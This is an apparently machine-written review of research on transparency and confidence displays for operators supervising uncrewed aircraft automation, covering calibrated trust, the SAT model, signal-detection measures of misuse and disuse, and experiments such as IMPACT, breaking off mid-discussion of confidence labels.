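# Transparency displays and operator trust in uncrewed aircraft

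## What the operator must judge, and how trust is measured

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board. Software does most of the flying, and an operator on the ground supervises one or more aircraft and can accept or overrule the software's proposals. A transparency display is any part of the operator's screen that shows the automation's plans, reasoning, confidence or predicted outcomes. Designers add these displays so that operators will rely on the automation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the displays achieve this, and the answer depends a good deal on how the researchers define success.

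### The operator's job

People already do this work with small drones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a remote pilot at the delivery company FlyTrex who watches up to ten drones at once over the Dallas area. The pilot follows each delivery through GPS, lasers and sensors rather than steering the drones, and steps in when something goes wrong. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after take-off and the pilot brought the drone back.

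Larger aircraft are at an earlier stage. Ryan (2026), in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, reported a demonstration of autonomous cargo operations backed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A few months earlier, NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing autonomous aircraft, completed a simulation in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three aircraft in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the supervisor also had to talk to air traffic controllers, both in routine flight and in contingencies, while researchers measured response times, delays, situational awareness and workload (mental demand).

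Nobody knows how many aircraft one person can safely supervise. When researchers at NASA's Langley centre showed operators mock-ups of a display for ten vehicles, the operators expected their attention to suffer badly. The researchers concluded, according to Aerospace America, that operators could focus on only one issue at a time and that going from four vehicles to ten would change the task fundamentally. This conclusion rests on operators' opinions more than on measured performance, but it fits what pilots and controllers described in another NASA exercise. In that exercise, reported in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff took 13 aviation experts through 25 imagined scenarios with large uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, a single pilot has three aircraft, one arriving at a major airport, one 50 nautical miles from a small airfield and one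 that has just departed. One of them meets a developing weather cell. The pilot has to plan a route around it, clear the route with air traffic control and keep watching the other two aircraft, and if that is too much, hand an aircraft to a colleague.

Suppose the automation on a cargo aircraft detects a storm building across its route and proposes a diversion to the north. The operator can accept the diversion or reject it and keep the aircraft on its present course. The proposal may well be right, but it could be wrong if, for example, the storm is also drifting north or the fuel calculation left out a headwind. A transparency display could show the proposed route, the weather and fuel figures behind it, the expected arrival time, and the automation's confidence level for all of these. The best-known scheme for sorting such information is the situation awareness-based agent transparency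 (SAT) model. The operator has to decide whether this diversion is a good one, usually with little time and two other aircraft to supervise.

### Calibrated trust

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation's advice is correct. If 95 of every 100 diversions it proposes are the better choice, its reliability is 95%. Trust is harder to define. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, on which most later work draws, Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

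Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust changes with the automation's capability. It matters at least as much in the storm example. An operator with good resolution might trust the route planner in steady weather and doubt it when storms are moving fast, while one with poor resolution trusts it about equally in both.

The right average level of trust is not enough. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes a pattern called probability matching, in which people follow automation about as often as it is correct. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time and an operator accepts 75% of its proposals, picked at random. The operator accepts three quarters of both the good proposals and the bad ones, and so makes the right choice in 62.5% of cases. Accepting every proposal would have given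 75%. Operators therefore need trust that matches what the automation can do in the case at hand.

The usual terms for the resulting errors come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of automation that could help. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers who run experiments with decision aids use both terms more narrowly, with misuse meaning accepting wrong advice and disuse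 meaning rejecting correct advice.

### Why trust ratings do not settle the matter

Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire. A common one has twelve statements about the system, which the participant rates on a seven-point scale. Reliance differs from trust because it is what the operator does, such as accepting the diversion, leaving the automation switched on, or turning to another aircraft without checking. Many studies have nonetheless used trust ratings as a measure of reliance.

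Lee and See argued against this on theoretical grounds. They drew on a psychological model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so it is only one influence on what an operator does. An operator may trust the route planner but have no time to engage it, or may accept a diversion despite doubting it because another aircraft needs attention. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects what they do.

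Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, by which they mean reliance as behaviour. The correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's dissertation, which reviews the same question, reports a weighted average correlation of .15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour.

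The correlations behind that average range from −.23 to .71, and some of the samples are tiny (the .71 comes from six people). A weak correlation between people also doesn't prove that trust has no effect within one person. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust and dependence both tended to rise, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast, so ratings probably exaggerate how far behaviour has changed. There is also some evidence that trust has more to do with checking the automation than with accepting its output. In the few eye-movement results Patton could collect, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31.

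Newer experiments had similar results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, ran two experiments with a ship collision-avoidance aid and found relatively low correlations between trust and compliance in both. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who handled four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. Workload predicted whether they followed a prompt to switch it on, and the type of task predicted whether they switched it on unprompted. A study of 17 people could easily miss a modest effect of trust, but these participants were working aviators, whereas most studies use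 students.

People can also change how much they rely on an aid without changing their trust ratings. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange with the help of an aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust ratings did not change reliably in either group, but the groups diverged in how often they gave up their own answer for the aid's, in line with its reliability. Neither group's trend was statistically significant on its own.

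Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a drone collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. Both kinds of error lowered trust by about the same amount, but people acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and were readier to take its silence as a sign of safety when it was prone to false alarms. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this difference in behaviour.

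### Counting the four outcomes

Researchers can measure behaviour directly by counting operators' decisions. An operator either accepts or rejects advice that is either correct or wrong, which gives four outcomes. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the report that set out the SAT model, sorts decisions this way and takes its names for the outcomes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise.

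| | Operator accepts the diversion | Operator rejects the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Diversion is correct** | Hit: the aircraft avoids the storm | Miss (disuse): the aircraft stays on the worse route |
| **Diversion is wrong** | False alarm (misuse): the aircraft takes the worse route | Correct rejection: the aircraft stays on the better route |

Chen and colleagues also list the case in which the operator rightly overrules the automation but then substitutes a bad plan. This can happen when avoiding a storm, because there are many possible routes around it. Experiments that offer only two options exclude this kind of error, so they may slightly overstate how well operators perform.

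The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. The remaining wrong advice, the share that the operator accepts, is F, so the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. Two further measures combine H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong advice. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often, as the random operator above did. Response bias, c, measures the operator's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and is negative when the operator leans towards accepting.

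An experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, shows how these measures can part company. Students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. When the aid was wrong, it had missed some factor such as rain or miscalculated its effect, much as a route planner might with a headwind. For half the missions the display showed little more than how the aid weighed the vehicles' capabilities. For the other half it also showed the aid's calculations and the projected results. These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no information about the aid's confidence:

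| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .85 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias (c) | −.23 | −.40 |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |

(Putting the average rates into the formulas gives a slightly lower d′, because Tatasciore and colleagues worked it out for each student first.)

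Trust went up, workload went down, and the students told good advice from bad more accurately overall, as measured by d′. The gain in d′ came almost entirely from accepting more of the correct advice. Each display came with 25 wrong recommendations, and the students accepted about seven of them in both cases. The change usefully reduced disuse (rejecting correct advice) but had almost no effect on misuse (accepting wrong advice).

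Leaning towards accepting advice is sensible when the advice is usually right, so the lower value of c is not a fault in itself. If both kinds of error are equally serious, signal detection theory puts the best value of c at about −.61 for students with a d′ of 1.79 and an aid that is right three times in four. The students leaned less towards accepting than this with both displays. In flight, though, the two errors are rarely equally serious. Rejecting a good diversion may mean a late arrival or a second look at the route, while accepting a bad one may put the aircraft in the storm.

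A display therefore reduces overtrust only if operators reject more of the automation's wrong advice. Higher trust ratings are not evidence of this, and neither is more frequent agreement with the automation, since overtrust would also increase agreement. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a clear view of unreliable automation should lower it.

A higher correct rejection rate is not enough either, because an operator can get one by becoming suspicious of all recommendations. Suppose an operator starts with the students' rates on the less transparent display and stops leaning towards acceptance, so that c rises to zero, but gets no better at telling good advice from bad. The correct rejection rate rises from .72 to about .79, but the hit rate falls from .85 to about .79. Over 100 missions, that operator catches roughly two more bad recommendations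 and rejects four or five more good ones. So the hit rate must not fall. Workload must not rise either, because an operator studying why one aircraft is avoiding a storm has two others to watch.

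## The case for showing plans, reasoning and projections

An operator who sees only the words "divert north" can judge the advice by little more than a general impression of how good the route planner is. If the screen also shows that the planner used an old weather report and assumed the storm would stay where it is, the operator can check this against what air traffic control has just said on the radio. Supporters of transparency displays expect such checks to reduce both misuse and disuse, because the same information should help operators reject bad diversions and accept good ones. In 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida published the SAT model, which sets out what these displays should show. Researchers from the same circle also ran the main experiments on it.

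### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues treat transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In this literature, an agent is software that pursues goals with some independence, as the route planner does. Chen and colleagues started from psychologist Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which describes what a person knows about a changing environment. Endsley separates perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot perceives heavy rain on the radar, comprehends that it lies across the route, and projects that the aircraft will reach it in 40 minutes.

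Endsley's theory concerns the operator's mind. To describe the automation, Chen and colleagues drew on the belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995 for software agents. Such a program has beliefs (its information about the world), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has settled on). For the route planner, the storm's position would be a belief, on-time delivery would be a desire, and taking the northern route would be an intention.

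Chen and colleagues also used earlier work on trust by John Lee, of Lee and See, according to which an operator needs to understand automation's purpose, process and performance. Purpose concerns whether people are using the automation for what its designers intended. Process concerns whether its algorithm suits the task, and performance concerns how reliable, predictable and capable it is. In 2012, Lee proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, simply enough not to overwhelm the operator.

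The resulting model has three levels. Level 1 shows the automation's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 shows the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the automation took into account. Level 3 shows the predicted outcome, with the likelihood of success or failure and any uncertainty in the prediction. Some later experiments separated the uncertainty information from the rest of Level 3 and labelled it U, to test its effect on its own.

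The levels resemble Endsley's, in which each level of awareness builds on the one below it. But Chen and colleagues say that transparency may not be cumulative, and that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. This is plausible, since an operator with a storm ten minutes away could have time to read only "north, landing with 45 minutes of fuel". The experiments on uncrewed vehicles described below didn't test this idea, because they added the levels in order and no participant saw plans and projections without the reasoning.

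Chen and colleagues wanted operators' trust to follow the automation's reliability, and did not offer the model as a way to raise trust. They also warned that workload would probably rise as displays showed more, because operators would have more to read and process. They thought designers could offset part of this increase by having the automation calculate projections for the operator and by combining related information in a single graphic.

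### A display for the storm diversion

Chen and colleagues collected design ideas for each level, many of them from Kilgore and Voshell's work on displays for uncrewed vehicles. These ideas are enough to sketch a display for the storm diversion. Suppose the northern route is 300 nautical miles long, and the aircraft cruises at 150 knots and has fuel for 2 hours and 45 minutes.

| | On the map | In text | In graphics |
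|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: plan** | Present route as a solid line, northern route as a dashed line | "Divert north of storm. Destination unchanged." | Gauges for fuel, speed and altitude |
| **Level 2: reasoning** | Storm shaded, closed airspace to the south outlined | "Southern route crosses closed airspace. Weather report 50 minutes old." | Scales comparing the diversion with the present route on safety, time and fuel |
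| **Level 3: projection** | Expected positions of storm and aircraft in 30 and 60 minutes | "Arrival in 2 hours with 45 minutes of fuel left." | Blocks for the fuel that the diversion will use, with a red line at the reserve |
| **Uncertainty (U)** | Pale band around the storm's expected edge | "No wind data for northern route. Plan assumes still air." | Remaining fuel as a range instead of a single value |

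The dashed line comes from FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface in which a proposed path turns solid once the operator confirms it. Kilgore and Voshell suggested the fuel blocks. They also suggested using icon size and opacity to show which vehicle suits a task, with the fastest to arrive drawn largest and the badly equipped ones faded. An operator could then see at a glance why the automation had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

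Suppose the planner has left out a 30-knot headwind on the northern route. In still air, the 300-mile flight takes two hours at 150 knots and leaves 45 minutes of fuel. Against the wind, the aircraft covers only 120 miles an hour, so the flight takes two and a half hours and leaves 15 minutes of fuel. Level 1 does not show the operator this error. Level 3, if anything, makes matters worse, because its reassuring figure of 45 minutes comes from the same faulty calculation. Level 2 offers a better chance of catching the error, but the operator has to notice that wind is missing from the planner's reasons, which is easy to overlook.

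The uncertainty text is the most useful line on the screen in this case because it states the assumption. But it can appear only if the software registers that the wind data are missing. If the planner has a wrong wind reading that isn't flagged, the display will be wrong at every level and show no sign of a problem. The operator can then catch the error only with information from another source, such as a report from another pilot.

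Designers also need to take care over how they show the age of a weather report. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. When operators had little other information about the area, they were less inclined to accept the agent's advice uncritically if it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. Adding the age of the report ("1 hour") removed this benefit. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) note that the age of a report is ambiguous and can be hard to interpret. For the storm diversion, "storm may have moved 15 miles since last report" would probably help the operator more than "50 minutes old", because it includes the consequence of the delay.

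### Ways to draw uncertainty

Chen and colleagues, who reviewed the research for their 2014 report, call it "anything but clear" on how to display uncertainty, but they advise against relying on numerical probabilities. One reason is that people misread values near the ends of the scale. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it makes failures five times rarer.

Graphics often convey uncertainty better than probabilities do. In a 2013 air traffic control experiment described by Chen and colleagues, Bass, Baumgart and Shepley used colours and symbols to mark the margin of error around aircraft speeds and headings. This helped people more than the automation's probability estimate did, with or without the logic behind the estimate. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further, an early sign that more information does not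 always help. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reports a similar result from Finger and Bisantz, whose participants judged whether icons represented hostile or friendly objects. Those who saw icons degraded in proportion to the uncertainty did better than those who saw the same icons with probabilities attached.

The pale band and fuel range on the storm display are an application of this advice. If the headwind could be anything from zero to 30 knots, an accurate graphic is a bar that stretches from 15 to 45 minutes of remaining fuel. An operator who wants at least 30 minutes in reserve can see at once that the bar extends below that.

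Designers have not agreed on what visual cues such as fading should mean. Kilgore and Voshell faded an icon to show that a vehicle was badly equipped for the task, whereas a faded icon in one of the experiments below meant that the automation was uncertain about the vehicle. Chen and colleagues also list a scheme in which greater opacity stands for greater uncertainty. An operator who moved between such displays could read a warning as its opposite, which makes training and consistency across the screens in one control room important.

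Wording can also affect the decision. People tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as one between losses than when the same choice is framed as one between gains. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. For the storm diversion, the display would show "90% chance of landing with full reserve" instead of "10% chance of landing below reserve". This advice conflicts slightly with the aim of catching bad recommendations, because a screen full of success figures might also make operators more likely to accept them.

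### Two-way communication

In the 2014 model, information flows only from the automation to the operator, who can only accept or overrule. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the model in 2018 so that the operator can also send information back. In their example, a planner weighs several constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. Once the display shows that constraint, the operator can tell the planner to ignore it.

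In the storm example, the planner has ruled out the southern route because of closed airspace. If a controller has just reopened that airspace, the operator removes the constraint and the planner works out a new route, with new reasons and a new projection. The extended model describes this as a loop in which a change of plan alters the reasoning and the expected outcome, and the automation plans again when events differ from the projection. The operator can step in at any point to correct the goal, the reasoning or the forecast. Being able to make these corrections partly addresses a practical problem with overruling the automation, since rejecting a bad diversion leaves the aircraft without a route.

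The extension borrows from Lyons's 2013 model. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) summarises that model as defining transparency through shared intent and shared awareness between person and machine. Under the model's teamwork dimension, the machine should convey which tasks belong to the person, which belong to the machine and which need both. The original SAT model does not cover this. A SAT display could fully explain the northern diversion and still leave it unclear whether the operator or the software should request clearance from air traffic control. For an operator supervising three aircraft, that misunderstanding could matter as much as a mistaken view of the storm.

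The case for two-way communication was largely theoretical in 2018. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expected it to help operators calibrate their trust and to spare them information they don't need, but left the experiments for later. Two-way communication also adds work, because somebody has to enter the corrections. Chen and colleagues considered a chat box for this and noted that it would require either extensive operator training or software that could reliably interpret ordinary language.

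### The first IMPACT experiment

The experiments most directly relevant to uncrewed aircraft came from IMPACT, a project funded by the US Department of Defense. IMPACT let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles by calling "plays", which are templates for common manoeuvres. The automation filled in details such as which vehicles to send and by what route. The researchers built a simplified version that students could learn quickly.

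Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants defend a military base with a mixed team of air, ground and surface vehicles. For each mission the agent offered Plan A, which it recommended, and Plan B as a fallback. Every participant used three displays, with eight missions on each:

- Level 1 gave basic information about the plans.
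- Level 1+2 added the agent's reasoning, including a pie chart of the importance it attached to vehicle speed, sensor coverage and other capabilities.
- Level 1+2+3 added projected outcomes and marked some of them as uncertain by making the icons translucent.

Plan A was the better choice in five of the eight missions. In the other three it was wrong because the agent, though it calculated correctly, lacked information that the participant had received, such as an intelligence report or a change in the commander's wishes. A transparency display ought to help most in this situation. A participant who has just read that the sea is getting rougher, and can see that Plan A depends on a fast surface vessel, has the information needed to reject the plan.

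When the display included the agent's reasoning, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. Both rates were highest with all three levels. The increase in correct rejections means that the display reduced misuse as well as disuse. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time, or in workload as measured by participants' ratings and objective measures. This is the best evidence in the SAT literature that a display can curb overtrust without distracting the operator.

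The improvement in performance came mainly from Level 2, which added reasoning. Mercado and colleagues conclude that performance rose with the level of transparency, but Cha and colleagues, looking back at the data, describe the third level's effect as minimal compared with adding reasoning alone. The first experiment is therefore good evidence for showing reasons but weak evidence for showing projections. Cha and colleagues also found faults in the layout. The pie charts for the two plans sat one above the other, so participants had to compare them feature by feature, and participants made little use of the map.

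Trust ratings rose with each richer display, although the agent was wrong three times in eight throughout. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say that trust was best calibrated with all three levels, by which they mean that participants accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. That describes behaviour, and the rise in ratings is harder to interpret. Participants may have begun with too little trust, or a richer display may simply look more competent. The extra trust did no visible harm in this experiment, since correct rejections also rose.

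### The follow-up and the price of uncertainty information

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) studied the same base-defence task with a redesigned display. The participants were students, and the agent's advice was again right in five missions out of eight. This time the least transparent display already included reasoning (Level 1+2). The second added projections (Level 1+2+3), and the third added uncertainty (Level 1+2+3+U).

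The new layout addressed the old one's faults. Each plan had its own map, where larger icons marked faster vehicles and faded icons marked vehicles with uncertain capabilities or timing. Four scales beside the maps showed the plans' ratings for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each scale had a circle for Plan A and another for Plan B, so a student could see which plan was ahead. The scales were arranged from left to right in order of importance. A hollow circle marked an uncertain rating, and yellow text at the same height on the screen gave the cause of the uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to handle it.

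Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that the students performed best with the fullest display, without a higher workload, though they took longer to respond. They accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones with that display than with the one that stopped at the agent's reasoning.

The follow-up therefore supports the first experiment's finding on misuse. It also suggests that information beyond the agent's reasons can help, which the first experiment gave little evidence for. Cha and colleagues present the improvement with uncertainty information as the main finding. But the fullest display added both projections and uncertainty to the plainest one, so comparing the two cannot show how much each addition contributed.

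Students may have done better partly because the fuller display made them spend longer on each decision, regardless of what it showed. The first experiment suggests this is not the full explanation, since accuracy improved there without any slowing. A short delay matters little when the storm is half an hour away, but it could matter a great deal after a collision warning. Other work has found larger drawbacks. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite an experiment by Helldin and others on classifying targets, in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but raised workload and slowed decisions.

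In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) evaluated the redesigned interface with a focus group, usability tests and an experiment. Students performed better when the display showed uncertainty, but they appeared to find it less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies of displays built on the SAT model, found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust any further. A design team that relied on user ratings alone would probably have removed the uncertainty information, even though decisions were best when it was shown.

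Uncertainty information doesn't always help. The same research programme tested SAT displays for a small ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In the first experiment, Boyce and colleagues divided 45 students among three displays and found no differences in situation awareness. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report better results with a redesigned display. Students understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when they saw projections as well as plans and reasons, but adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit.

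The time available may explain part of the difference. Students in the IMPACT experiments had two minutes to choose a plan and could read why the agent was unsure. The robot's display was meant for glances by students who were also watching for threats. An operator with three cargo aircraft sometimes has time to read and sometimes can only glance. A line about missing wind data is useful to someone planning a route around a distant storm, but it may go unread while another aircraft is on final approach.

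### How far the results reach

The IMPACT experiments suggest that showing an agent's reasons helps people decide when to follow it, at least when they have information the agent lacks. A shipping study from outside the original group adds support. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe (2024) tested a transparency model for ships that avoid collisions autonomously and found effects on situation awareness and task performance, but not on mental workload. Australian experiments, covered in a later section, used more missions and examined wrong advice more closely.

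The participants in the IMPACT experiments were students using an interface simplified for beginners. Experienced operators might need the explanations less, because they can work out the planner's reasons themselves, or they might use them better, because they know which reasons to doubt. The experiments did not test either possibility. They also varied only what the agent showed, not its tone. Researchers have studied tone far less than content, although a small study has compared critical agents with complimentary ones.

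The choice between two plans made misuse easier to avoid. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right, and the display already showed Plan B's merits next to Plan A's. A student could therefore safely act on a vague doubt about the recommendation. An operator who doubts the northern diversion may have no second plan on the screen, and has to weigh that doubt against the trouble of finding another route as the storm approaches.

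The agent also made errors in three of every eight missions, so a student who accepted every plan would have been wrong 37.5% of the time, and anyone paying attention had good reason to check each one. All of the errors occurred because the agent lacked facts that the student had. The experiments did not test an agent that miscalculates from complete information, like the planner with the faulty fuel figure, where the projection on the screen repeats the mistake. They also did not test an agent that is right several hundred times in a row. An operator who has watched a route planner succeed that often has much less reason to read its explanation for the next diversion, and the explanation cannot prevent misuse if the operator doesn't read it.

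## The case for showing how confident the automation is

A confidence display shows the automation's estimate of how likely its current advice is to be correct. Supporters say this addresses the problem of unread explanations, because the operator can skip the explanation when the figure is high and study it when the figure is low.

An operator cannot use overall reliability to decide which diversions to check. If the planner is right 95% of the time, the operator can expect about five of the next hundred diversions to be bad, but all hundred look equally risky. Suppose the planner marked ten of them as doubtful, including four of the five bad ones. The operator could catch four errors by checking those ten, compared with an average of 0.5 by checking ten at random.

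The idea fits theories of how people supervise machines, which Tatasciore and colleagues review. According to these theories, people look where they expect to find something worth knowing, so a low confidence figure gives them a reason to look. A high figure saves time by giving them a reason not to look, but it also makes them less likely to notice an error.

### Confidence, uncertainty and reasons

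The uncertainty information in the IMPACT displays, such as "fog may slow the aircraft", concerns one of the planner's inputs, whereas a confidence figure concerns its final recommendation. Suppose fog could delay the aircraft by 20 minutes on the northern route, while the present route runs into the storm. The planner's estimate of the arrival time can be very uncertain even when the northern route is almost certainly better, so its confidence figure should be high. But if the two routes differ by only a minute, slight uncertainty about the wind could reverse the recommendation, and the confidence figure should be close to 50%.

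A reason such as "Southern route crosses closed airspace" gives the operator a fact to check, but doesn't show how often the planner is right when it offers that reason. A figure such as "62% confident" gives the odds, but an operator who sees only the figure knows to be careful without knowing what to check.

The SAT model blurs the distinction between transparency and confidence a little, because its third level includes the likelihood of success. Tatasciore and colleagues nonetheless treat the two as separate, partly because people have well-known biases when handling probabilities. The good results with uncertainty information in IMPACT therefore don't show that confidence figures work, and evidence for that has to come from other experiments.

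### Pilots and the icing aid

The founding study in aviation is McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). It tested a neural-network decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also had a graph of its current confidence, updated throughout the flight.

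The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. These results are impressive because the participants were professionals and a stall is much more serious than a wrong click.

However, the pilots did not always use the graph to decide what to check. Tatasciore and colleagues report that many simply rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. This rule suited this particular aid, which was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Few designers would knowingly install a route planner whose low-confidence advice was usually wrong, and with a better planner the same rule could do more harm than good.

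### Graded alarms

Alarms pose a similar problem, because an alarm is in effect advice to act. Designers usually set alarms to go off on weak evidence, since a missed emergency is worse than a false alert. People then get many false alerts and learn to ignore the alarm. A likelihood alarm is meant to prevent this by grading the alerts, for example with red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one.

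*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared binary alarms with graded ones in a simulated chemical plant. In the study, 44 master's students ordered chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that the system had flagged. The system flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and about 29 of the 68 were faulty. When all 68 alerts were red, students responded to 38 of them. In the graded version, 16 alerts were red and 52 were yellow, and 88% of the red alerts and 29% of the yellow ones were genuine. Students responded to all 16 red alerts and 12 of the yellow ones.

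The graded alarm led to fewer unnecessary repairs, so it reduced misuse. It did not reduce the number of faulty containers students let through, which Wiczorek and colleagues regard as the more serious error. About 15 of the yellow alerts were genuine, but the students could not inspect the containers and had to guess which alerts those were.

In an earlier experiment using the same simulation, some participants could check alerts against the raw data. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that graded alarms raised trust, compliance with alarms and performance on both tasks. People did best when they could also check the raw data. This option took time away from their other task with plain alarms, but not with graded alarms. These findings are some of the clearest support for the idea that confidence information can direct checking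 to where it is needed.

Other comparisons are less favourable to graded alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for conflicting traffic while performing a task similar to flying, and found no benefit from three levels of alert over two. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey found that a four-stage alarm helped people tell real faults from false alerts, but so did a plain alarm that went off only on stronger evidence. The plain alarm also led to the fewest missed faults. Some of the benefit of grading may therefore come from not treating weak evidence as an alarm.

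High ratings can also encourage misuse. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports an experiment in which 41 students looked for a target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 25%, 50% or 75%, and these ratings were accurate. Students reasonably reported more targets as the rating rose. But when the image was poor and contained no target, they reported one 81% of the time at the highest rating, compared with 57% without the aid. They were also more willing to agree with the aid when told it was a highly advanced system with superior test scores.

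### Experiments that found no benefit

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. For some participants, the answer included a rating of its strength, such as "Orange 2.14". The aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 with the ratings and by 0.55 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. A third experiment, which repeated the first with points for correct answers, produced a similar gain of 0.58.

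The ratings were very informative. Given the way Bartlett and McCarley generated them, an answer rated 2.14 had about a 99.8% chance of being right, while one rated 0.2 had only about a 65% chance. Participants knew that higher was better but had no way to convert a rating into a probability. A follow-up found no support for the idea that this explains the null result. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley expressed the aid's confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal label, and performance was similar with all four.

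The participants in the 2017 experiments were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have reached 93% by always copying the aid's answers. Their main error was therefore relying on the aid too little (disuse), which the ratings did not eliminate.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels on a task much closer to the operator's. In their experiment with 131 students, described earlier, 67 also saw a label on each recommendation marking the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant 60% and 90% confidence, and the aid's recommendations were correct at those rates.

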